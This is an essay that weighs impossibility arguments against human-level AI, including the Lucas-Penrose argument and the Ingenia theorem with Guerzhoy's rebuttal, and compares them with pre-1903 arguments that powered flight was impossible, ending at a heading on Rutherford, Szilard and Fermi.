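According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans can be built, even in principle. Lucas's own paper suggests a weaker conclusion. He accepted that people would one day build machines to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might far outdo people in nearly all respects. He called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and said he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. A machine that could do surgery and prove theorems but could not show that one formula about itself was true would still do practically all the intellectual work that people do.

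Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might have a mind of its own. In his view, it would then no longer count as a machine "within the meaning of the act", because nobody could predict what it would do from how its parts behaved. People would have found a second way of making minds. Penrose proposed that the brain depends on physical processes that no Turing machine could reproduce. Even if he were right, Chalmers's point that human-level AI need not be a computer program would still apply.

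The step from theorems about formal systems to conclusions about machines is also weaker for modern AI than for the theorem-proving machines Lucas had in mind. A language model follows exact rules when it multiplies its stored numbers, but those rules don't prevent it from printing "7 is even" one day and "7 is odd" the next. Turing had already said in a 1947 lecture that the theorems show only that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

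Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved a similar result in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They show that no system can be all three. The result is useful to anyone who hopes to build a system that never makes a false claim, but it doesn't rule out human-level AI, because every person sometimes makes false claims.

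### The Ingenia theorem

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating a human-like machine by learning from data is intractable because of the time and data required. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works in ideal conditions.

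Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation, encoded as a string of n bits, and b is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

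probability that A(s) is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat this rate by a small margin ε(n), which must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

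That is a remarkably low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that she still can't clear it in a reasonable time. Their proof uses another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program, no longer than k, predicts y from x perfectly; or
- no program of that length predicts y with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

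The problem is to tell which case holds. The second is practically the same as tossing a coin. If n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, the advantage over a coin is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues, relying on a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, say that telling the two cases apart is intractable even though they are so different.

They connect the two problems with a *reduction*, which is a way of using a solution to one problem to solve another:

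1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. There are only two behaviours, so guessing works half the time.
3. Run M on these data many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

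M should sooner or later produce a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and can't produce one if none exists. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does AI-by-Learning.

The proof also rests on an assumption about computation in general. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is "NP-hard". NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for everything in NP. The result therefore rules out a fast method for learning programs only if some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even by a computer that can make random choices. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. Most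 experts believe both, but nobody has proved either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately, however impressive it looks. They apply this to separate abilities such as language and perception as well as to the whole mind. They also deny that engineers could build the abilities one by one and combine them, because that would be a fast way to solve a problem that has no fast solution.

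### Which distribution the proof is about

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the reduction. In the informal description, 𝒟 is a distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the reduction, M has to learn from whatever data the Perfect-vs-Chance problem provides, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail completely on such data. Such a method would not contradict Hirahara's result, so there would be no reason to conclude that it can't exist.

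The appendix to the original paper does stipulate that M must work "regardless of the distribution". With this stipulation the proof can go through, but it shows only that no method can tractably learn from *every* distribution that a computer can sample quickly. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples. The claim about human-like AI concerns one particular distribution, and a task can be impossible in general but easy in the cases that matter. For example, no program can shorten every possible file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, but zip programs still shrink most documents because documents are full of patterns.

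Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by changing its subject. Nothing in the mathematics depends on human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same steps would then "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify them, although a neural network did so in 2012. Because a defender might reply that the researchers had solved an intractable problem, Guerzhoy adds a task that is clearly easy, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to add up the brightness of the pixels and divide by their number.

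Language models are also difficult to reconcile with the theorem's supposed consequences. Given the previous thousand words of a text, they can predict the next word that a person wrote far more often than a blind guess, which would be right once in 50,000 tries with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. This doesn't make them human-level, but it meets a standard set just above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their definition.

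Children are another problem for the broad reading. Within a few years they learn to behave like people, partly by watching people. Their genes no doubt help a great deal, but Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts with the same help. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every method, it is unclear how children could do it.

Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The nearest thing to a defence is that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, a restriction that Guerzhoy says both the paper and van Rooij herself have treated as significant. This restriction can make learning much easier. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a learning problem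 that needs exponentially many examples in general but only polynomially many if the learner has to handle only such distributions.

The restriction isn't nearly enough, because a computer can quickly generate strings of nonsense that no person would produce, or the output of cryptographic functions designed to hide every pattern. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as these. If anything, Blanc and colleagues' result counts against the defence, because it shows how much the difficulty of learning can depend on which distributions one allows.

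Even a correct result about the hardest cases might have little bearing on what programs can do in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the computation theory blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption codes remain unbroken. Programs do this by solving the cases people care about, which are often not the hardest ones.

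### Who has to prove what

Rapaport takes the failure of such arguments as grounds for optimism. He says in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a formal proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no proof so far has been generally accepted. On this view, researchers can reasonably continue until someone produces one.

This is sensible advice about research, but it doesn't settle what to believe. Nobody has an accepted proof that all of cognition *is* computable. The lack of an impossibility proof is evidence that AI is possible only to the extent that someone would probably have found such a proof by now if it were impossible. Suppose a person is 50 per cent confident that cognition is computable, and thinks that if it weren't, there would be a one-in-five chance that somebody would already have proved it. The lack of a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or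 1.25, and her confidence should rise only to about 56 per cent. If she thought the chance was four in five, the ratio would be 5 and her confidence should rise to about 83 per cent. A chance close to four in five is hard to justify, because many true mathematical statements have gone unproved for centuries.

Rapaport is also only partly right that a formal proof is required. One would need a proof to show that a mathematical function is uncomputable, and also observations to show that people compute it. If neuroscientists found that neurons depended on a physical process that no computer could simulate, they would have strong evidence against AI on digital computers, and much of it would come from experiments.

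Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must prove that a tractable procedure for building it exists and that they have it. They are right that "inevitable" needs strong support, but someone who says only that human-level AI is likely needs to give evidence rather than a proof.

### What a successful proof would look like

Impossibility proofs about AI succeed when they target a particular kind of machine. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, gives the example of n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model can't add arbitrarily long whole numbers, because long enough numbers won't fit in the text it can use. Similarly, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that single-layer neural networks, the simplest kind, can't represent certain functions. Each result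 rests on an exact definition, and it carries over easily to real programs because they are almost the same as the mathematical versions.

People run into trouble when they extend such results by analogy. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller noticed that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy suggests that Bender and Koller were thinking of something like an n-gram model.

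Repairing the Ingenia theorem would require finding a mathematical property that makes a distribution hard to learn, then showing that human behaviour has it. The second step would be partly empirical and, as Guerzhoy says, would require a precise definition of "human-like". The proof would also have to allow for a learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure that suits natural images, and some other structure may suit human behaviour.

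Proving that a small part of human behaviour is unlearnable need not show that human-level AI is impossible. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this is an interesting failure, since one can make almost anything unlearnable by leaving out the crucial data. It is also irrelevant to whether a machine can do the same work. Another person couldn't predict the encrypted message either, and a machine with its own key could encrypt messages perfectly well.

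Any more general proof has to be consistent with the existence of human beings. Guerzhoy points out that if people are physical and no physical process could tractably produce something with human-level language, then either P = NP or humans appeared on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks that someone who has to choose should doubt that P ≠ NP before believing in such an accident. So assuming that P ≠ NP to show that human-level AI is infeasible may beg the question.

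The dilemma is a weaker objection to a claim that one particular method cannot work, because evolution did not produce people by training a program on samples of human behaviour. Someone might still prove that a particular kind of network, trained on a particular kind of data with a realistic amount of computing power, will never become a competent mathematician. Engineers would then have to change the network, the data or the training method.

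## Powered flight: how careful reasoning went wrong

The arguments about flying machines before 1903 were much like the later ones about AI. Supporters pointed to birds, and opponents answered with arguments they sometimes called demonstrations. Several opponents were eminent scientists, and much of the physics they cited was correct. On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. We can therefore look for the premise that failed in each argument against powered flight.

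The dispute was about machines heavier than air, which have to push air downwards to stay up. Nobody disputed that people could go up in balloons, since they had been doing so for 120 years.

### The same birds, two conclusions

In *Flying-Machines*, published in Popular Science Monthly, Mather (1885) surveyed a long series of failures and still concluded that success was certain. Birds, he wrote, "completely refute" anyone who says that a flying machine is impossible. This existence argument has the same limits as the one from the brain. Birds show that no law of nature keeps a heavy body out of the air, but not that people can build a machine that flies, let alone one that carries a passenger.

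Mather filled part of the gap with two more premises. Steel is stronger than muscle, and engines could give more power for their weight than a bird can. He also did a calculation, starting from a table of the wing area that various animals have for each pound they weigh. A gnat has 48.9 square feet per pound, a sparrow 2.7, a pigeon 1.2 and the Australian crane only 0.41, yet the crane makes long journeys. Mather gave an imaginary 600-pound machine the proportions of the crane:

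- Its wings would have an area of 600 × 0.41 = 246 square feet.
- Each square foot would have to support 600 ÷ 246, or about 2.4 pounds.
- According to a table of wind pressures, air moving at about 22 miles an hour exerts that much pressure, so the machine would have to drive air downwards at that speed.
- Doing so would take at least 18 horsepower.

He thought seven and a half horsepower would be enough to keep it up in a stiff breeze. These were sensible estimates. The Wrights' Flyer weighed 605 pounds without its pilot and had an engine of about 12 horsepower.

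Mather was less successful at predicting the method. He wanted a machine that could lift itself from the ground by driving air downwards, and he dismissed fixed-wing designs that had to gain speed along the ground first. One was John Stringfellow's model of 1868, which Mather thought would have no practical value at full size. The Flyer had fixed wings and took off after a run along a rail.

In 1888 the geologist Joseph Le Conte used birds to argue for the opposite conclusion. His article in the same magazine, *The Problem of a Flying-Machine*, promised "absolute demonstration":

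1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly.
2. Animals are better machines than any that people can hope to build.
3. So no machine much heavier than 50 pounds can fly.
4. A flying machine would weigh at least 300 pounds with its engineer aboard.
5. Therefore a flying machine is impossible.

The reasoning is valid, but the second premise is false. The Wrights' engine weighed about 180 pounds and produced more power for its weight than an animal's body can sustain. Le Conte could not have learned this by studying animals. He needed to know how much power an engine could produce per pound, a figure engineers kept improving.

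Le Conte's other premises have not held up either. He thought no animal heavier than fifty pounds could fly, which was roughly the weight of the largest flying animals he knew of. Palaeontologists have since found *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct reptile that probably flew and, by many estimates, weighed over 400 pounds. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the aircraft Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, using only his own muscle power. With Allen aboard, it weighed about 215 pounds, which is less than Le Conte's minimum for a machine and four times his maximum for an animal.

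### Langley's measurements

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who became head of the Smithsonian Institution, took a more direct approach than Le Conte, who had tried to infer what a wing needs from the size of birds. From 1887 Langley fixed flat plates to the end of a long rotating arm and measured their lift and air resistance. He announced in 1891 that one horsepower could support about 200 pounds at 45 miles an hour. This was far too optimistic for a whole aircraft, because it left out friction and the resistance of everything except the plates. The Flyer managed about 62 pounds per horsepower. Le Conte revised his view in 1894 in the light of Langley's experiments.

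Two years later, in May 1896, Langley's steam-powered model Number 5 flew more than half a mile over the Potomac River. It weighed about 25 pounds and could not carry a person.

### What Kelvin wrote

Lists of bad predictions often attribute the sentence "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible" to the physicist Lord Kelvin. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks it as a misquotation with no known authentic source. The same page prints a genuine letter that Kelvin wrote on 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive Britain's Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined to join because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning, and he expected no good results from the trials he had heard about. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from an American aviation enthusiasts' association,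 quotes a newspaper interview from six years later in which he said that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be "practically successful".

Kelvin was badly wrong, but the invented sentence misrepresents his mistake by making it sound like the conclusion of a proof from physics. In the letter, he expressed very little confidence in powered flight and gave no reasons, so there is no premise to examine. Langley's model had already flown when he wrote it.

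### Newcomb and the square-cube law

The astronomer Simon Newcomb did give reasons. His main argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) was based on what is now called the *square-cube law*. When a body grows without changing shape, its area grows as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. Newcomb imagined two flying machines, identical except that one is twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger one weighs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much but has only 2 × 2 = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight. He added that the larger steam engine would have more than four but less than eight times the power of the smaller one.

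He concluded that small machines have the advantage and that the first to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. Animals seemed to confirm this. The most numerous fliers are small insects, and the largest, the condor, was said to struggle into the air after a large meal. He thought an aircraft that could carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force".

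*The Outlook for the Flying-Machine*, which Newcomb published in October 1903, illustrates the argument with an inventor whose flying machine fits in a watch case and can carry a button. The inventor then builds another twice the size, and Newcomb calculates that it may carry two or three buttons but no more than four. Some invented weights show why. Suppose the first machine weighs 1 gram and the button 3 grams, so the wings hold up 4 grams. The second machine has four times the wing area and can hold up 16 grams, but it weighs 8 grams, which leaves enough lift for two buttons. If he doubles the size again, the wings can hold up 64 grams and the machine weighs 64 grams, so it can only just lift itself. Anything larger will stay on the ground.

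This can't be right, because it would also ground most birds. The arithmetic assumes that the larger machine flies at the same speed as the smaller one. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Newcomb took account of S but forgot v. Lift grows with the *square* of speed, so a wing that has to support twice as much weight per square foot can do it by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. At that speed the second machine in the example holds up 32 grams, not 16. After subtracting its own 8 grams, it can carry eight buttons, which is the same load for its weight as the first machine carried.

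The extra speed takes more power, because power is the resistance of the air multiplied by the speed. For machines of the same shape, resistance grows in proportion to weight, so the larger machine meets 8 times the resistance and needs 8 × 1.4, or about 11, times the power. The Wrights met this problem as children, when they tried to build larger copies of a toy helicopter. In *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright (1908) recall their astonishment that the larger the toy, the less it flew. They write that a toy of twice the size needs eight times the power, which is a little low.

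By Newcomb's reckoning, doubling the machine's size multiplies the engine's power by between four and eight, but the machine needs eleven times as much. So a builder who keeps enlarging the same design will eventually reach a size at which the engine is too weak. We can't work out that size from the law alone, because it depends on how much power the engine had to spare at the start.

The size limit is also very sensitive to improvements in engines. A machine n times as long needs n^3.5 times the power. If a new engine gives twice the power for the same weight, and engine power grows in proportion to engine weight, or as n³, then the ratio of power needed to power available grows only as √n. The design can therefore become four times as long, and 64 times as heavy, before it reaches its limit again. At the pessimistic end of Newcomb's range, where engine power grows only as n², this ratio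 grows as n^1.5, and the design can still become about four times as heavy. Someone had to measure real engines to find the limit, and repeat the measurement whenever engines improved.

Strength of materials sets another limit. When every dimension doubles, a strut has four times the cross-section but carries eight times the weight, so the stress on it doubles. Newcomb was right to worry about this. He asked for a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium comes close on weight, at about 1.1 tonnes, though a sheet that thin would flop. The Wrights didn't need such a sheet because they got stiffness from the arrangement of the parts. They stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced one wing against the other with struts and wires, as in a bridge.

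Newcomb could have found evidence against his conclusion before the Wrights flew. Mather's table already showed that large birds fly with a hundredth of the wing area per pound that a gnat has. And in 1901 Newcomb predicted that the first flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect, although Langley's 25-pound model had flown five years earlier.

### October 1903

On 7 October 1903 Langley's assistant Charles Manly climbed into a full-sized version of the aircraft. A catapult launched it from the roof of a houseboat, and it fell straight into the Potomac. Two days later the New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial that made two arguments worth examining.

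The editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* assumed that Langley's equations were correct. It suggested, however, that nobody can build a machine exactly as calculated, and that in a flying machine even the smallest unavoidable error would probably be too large. This claim about tolerances is false, because a slightly lopsided aeroplane can still fly if its pilot can correct the effects, just as a cyclist can ride a bicycle with a bent wheel.

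The editorial's other argument was about evolution. It supposed that nature might take a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand years if the bird had no wings at all. Mathematicians and mechanics might then need between one million and ten million years, because living things try to fly and so assist their own development, whereas wood and iron are passive. The editorial thus assumed, without evidence, that human design is a thousand times slower than evolution. Chalmers's evolutionary argument for AI assumes the opposite, that people with foresight should be much faster than a process that has none. He would have been right about flight. Birds' ancestors took millions of years to develop it, while the Wrights could test a model wing in a wind tunnel, change its shape and test it again the same day.

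Langley tried again on 8 December and crashed again. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts that the Times then advised him, one week before the Wrights flew, to stop wasting his time and money on airships. His two crashes were good evidence that his machine or catapult was flawed, but poor evidence that flight was impossible. Early attempts at something difficult usually fail even when it is possible, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A magazine article of the time, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, defended him on similar grounds, saying that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

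Newcomb's second article appeared between the two crashes, on 22 October. It is more careful than its reputation in one respect, because it distinguishes two senses of "possible". Newcomb said it would take a bold prophet to set limits to future discoveries, and he allowed that the twentieth century might reveal forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. But he denied that anyone could use *known* materials, machinery and forces to build a practicable machine for carrying people long distances, and he considered this demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. He suggested that the missing ingredient might be a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or some way to make the Earth repel matter.

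The omission in the button example is odd because much of the article is about speed. Newcomb explained that a tilted plane will support any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. He then asked how the pilot would stop. He reasoned that only speed held the pilot up, so slowing down would make him fall and any engine failure would be fatal.

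Newcomb's argument contains two mistakes. First, a larger wing can fly more slowly, and the Flyer had five times the area of Newcomb's plane. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter from a history of aerodynamics at NASA, reproduces the telegram in which Orville reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour, or about 45 feet a second. He was flying into a 21-mile-an-hour wind, so his speed over the ground was about 10 miles an hour. Second, an aeroplane whose engine stops can glide down, exchanging height for speed, instead of dropping. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glider flights before he died in a crash in 1896. Gliding was dangerous, but Newcomb had claimed that it could not work at all.

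Newcomb also cited Hiram Maxim, whose steam-powered machine had lifted itself off its track in 1894. Because Maxim had not followed up this success, Newcomb thought it fair to deduce that the difficulty of landing was insurmountable. But inventors also stop because they run out of money or patience. The experiment itself was more informative and counted against Newcomb, because the machine weighed more than three tons and still generated enough lift to rise, although the square-cube law was supposed to make large machines hopeless.

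The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had already found the main logical gap: a builder could avoid the law by changing the design, for example by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true", and that his law applied only to two machines of different sizes built on the same model. He granted that ten thousand watch-case flyers might lift a man if their forces could be combined. To rule out flight with known materials, Newcomb therefore needed to show that no other design would work, and he had considered only a few. Landgrebe and Smith's survey of known mathematical methods leaves a similar gap.

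Newcomb also suggested that engineers might one day have to give up on flight, as mathematicians had given up on squaring the circle. But the proof that the circle can't be squared covers every construction with ruler and compass, including those nobody has tried. Newcomb had no such proof for combinations of wood, cloth and petrol engines.

### The machine that flew

The sizes of the machines show how little of the problem these arguments addressed. The figures for the two real aircraft include the pilot, and those for Langley's are approximate.

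| Machine | Weight (lb) | Wing area (sq ft) | Wing area per lb | Horsepower | Weight per horsepower (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mather's calculation, 1885 | 600 | 246 | 0.41 | 18 | 33 |
| Langley's full-sized machine, 1903 | 800 | 1,040 | 1.3 | 52 | 15 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 745 | 510 | 0.68 | 12 | 62 |

The Flyer was fifteen times as heavy as Le Conte's limit. Its wing area per pound was between the crane's and the vulture's (0.82 square feet for the vulture in Mather's table). It used no new metal or force. Later designers made much larger aircraft by making them faster, as the lift equation suggests. A fully loaded Boeing 747 carries about 150 pounds on each square foot of wing, roughly a hundred times as much as the Flyer did.

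Langley's machine looks better than the Flyer in this table, with nearly twice the wing area per pound and about four times the power for its weight. If wing area and engine power had been the whole problem, Langley would have flown first. He blamed the launching gear for the crashes, while later critics have blamed a frame that was too weak. Both may have been right. In their memoir of the experiments, Langley and Manly noted that a French aviator had flown nearly 500 feet in a machine of the same general type in 1907.

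Even if it had stayed in one piece, Langley's aircraft would have been hard to control. *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter in an early history of aviation, quotes Wilbur Wright dividing the difficulties into three classes: the wings, the power, and the balancing and steering of the machine in flight. In a lecture in September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article, Wilbur said that the first two were largely solved and the third remained. Le Conte's and Newcomb's arguments were mostly about the first two. Newcomb mentioned control only to say that a bird had a brain and nervous system while a machine would have to carry a man, whose 150 pounds he counted as dead weight, although in the Flyer that man controlled the aircraft.

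The reasoning also made people disbelieve reports that the Wrights had flown. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, thinks that few members of the public read Newcomb's articles but that editors did. The articles certainly circulated, since a Utah newspaper's digest, *The Prospects for Flying*, repeated the story of the machine and its buttons. Through 1904 and 1905 the Wrights flew over a cow pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, beside a public road and a tram line. Passengers called at the Dayton Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing about the flights. Its city editor, Dan Kumler, could have checked by taking an eight-mile tram ride, but he later told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." Someone who is nearly certain that a thing is impossible will need very strong evidence to accept a report of it. That is reasonable if the certainty is well founded, but here it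 came from a faulty argument.

Newcomb's claim remained literally defensible for a while, because he had denied only that people would fly "long distances" and the longest flight at Kitty Hawk covered 852 feet. This stopped being true on 5 October 1905, when Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Newcomb seems not to have heard of the flight, or not to have believed it, since he reprinted the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy* (1906) with its demonstration intact. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of what Newcomb had said about long distances.

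## What overturned predictions do and do not show

Some people cite Newcomb's mistake to argue that human-level AI is possible. They reason that experts were wrong to call flying machines impossible, so experts who call human-level AI impossible are wrong too. This isn't a valid deduction, because experts can be wrong about one thing and right about another. It could still be a reasonable bet if experts who call things impossible are usually wrong.

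Newcomb had met the same argument in 1901 from enthusiasts for flight. He summed up their view as "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and denied that this follows for a wonder "long sought and never found". He observed that anyone in 1800 imagining the coming century's inventions would probably have included the flying machine, but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. Because the great inventions had not been the ones people were looking for, he thought a long and fruitless search was a bad sign.

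He was right about the inference. But everything found after a long search was "long sought and never found" until then. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn one element into another, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford did it with nitrogen in 1919. How much a failed search proves depends on what the searchers had to work with, so centuries of failed attempts to fly with feathers and muscle are weak evidence about whether a petrol engine can power flight.

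### Why famous mistakes mislead

People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly and forget most of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have called 1,000 things impossible. Later events overturn 50 of these claims, and all 50 become famous. Only five of the 950 that still stand become famous.

| | Famous | Forgotten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 50 | 0 | 50 |
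| Still standing | 5 | 945 | 950 |

Someone who knows only the famous claims will see that experts were wrong in 50 cases out of 55, or 91 per cent. The true error rate is 5 per cent. The two rates differ because an overturned claim was certain to become famous, while a standing one had a 1 in 190 chance. Dividing the odds in the famous list, 10:1, by 190 gives the true odds of 1:19. To make this correction, a reader needs to know how likely each sort of claim was to become famous, which a list of famous mistakes doesn't provide.

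Time adds to the distortion, because a claim of impossibility can be refuted on a particular day but is never finally confirmed on one. Newcomb's article describes a correct claim of this kind that is now almost forgotten. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd.

The lists also include quotations that nobody can trace. Newcomb supposedly said in 1888 that astronomers were nearing the limit of what they could know, but Today in Science History notes that people always quote the remark without a source.

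The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke generalized from such cases in a 1962 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. He joked that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applied the law, half in jest, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was 58 and had said that superintelligent AI was possible.

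Clarke's evidence was a handful of famous failures, so it has the same selection problem. His law's claim that distinguished but elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible is also almost impossible to refute, because a claim of possibility has no deadline. The claim that they are very probably wrong when they call something impossible is surprisingly strong. Unless most of the things they judge are possible, they would have to be more likely to say "impossible" about something that is possible than about something that isn't. Writing about pseudoscience in 1977, Isaac Asimov proposed a corollary, recorded in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, that when the public rallies with great fervour round an idea that such scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

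### Three grounds for calling something impossible

Some claims of impossibility have much stronger support than others, and the strongest support is a theorem. Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass and a finite number of steps. If the circle's radius is 1, its area is π, so the square's side must be √π. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves some equation in powers of x with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation. This means √π doesn't either, so nobody can construct the square.

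The proof doesn't cover other tools. Someone who is also allowed to roll the circle half a turn along a line can mark off a length of exactly π and then construct √π with ruler and compass.

A claim can also rest on a well-tested law of nature, as the case against perpetual motion does. Inventors have often designed wheels with hinged weights that hang further from the axle on one side, hoping that the imbalance would keep the wheel turning. But each weight returns to its starting height after a full turn, so gravity adds as much energy on the way down as it removes on the way up. With no net gain in energy, friction stops the wheel. The conservation of energy extends this result to any machine that returns to its starting state. The law is empirical, but physicists have tested it so thoroughly that a working perpetual motion machine would upset most of physics.

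The weakest ground for calling something impossible is a survey of known means, such as Newcomb's. A claim that no known method works can be true when it is made, but concluding "never" also requires the premise that nobody will find another method. Any new material or instrument could prove that premise false. If each decade brought a 5 per cent chance of a suitable discovery (another invented figure), the chance of at least one over a century would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

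Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of heavenly bodies. He knew of no way to do it without a sample. Within a few years of his death in 1857, astronomers were identifying elements in the stars with the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours.

An argument from a law can also depend, less obviously, on a survey of known possibilities. Clarke imagines telling a physicist of 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal, brought together, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist replies, correctly, that energy can't come from nothing. He adds that it must come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a spring or some other known source, and that none is present. The law of conservation of energy still holds, but his list of sources was incomplete.

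In these examples the surveys failed while the theorem and the law survived, but most of the examples come from the list of famous mistakes, and some surveys have been right. In 1775, for example, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for squaring the circle or for perpetual motion machines. Lindemann proved that the circle can't be squared about a century later, and physicists did not state the general law of energy conservation until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying largely on a long record of failure. A proper comparison of error rates would require collecting claims of impossibility without regard to how they turned out, sorting them by their grounds and counting the failures. The extra premise is a better reason to trust surveys less, since it doesn't depend on a count.

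### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

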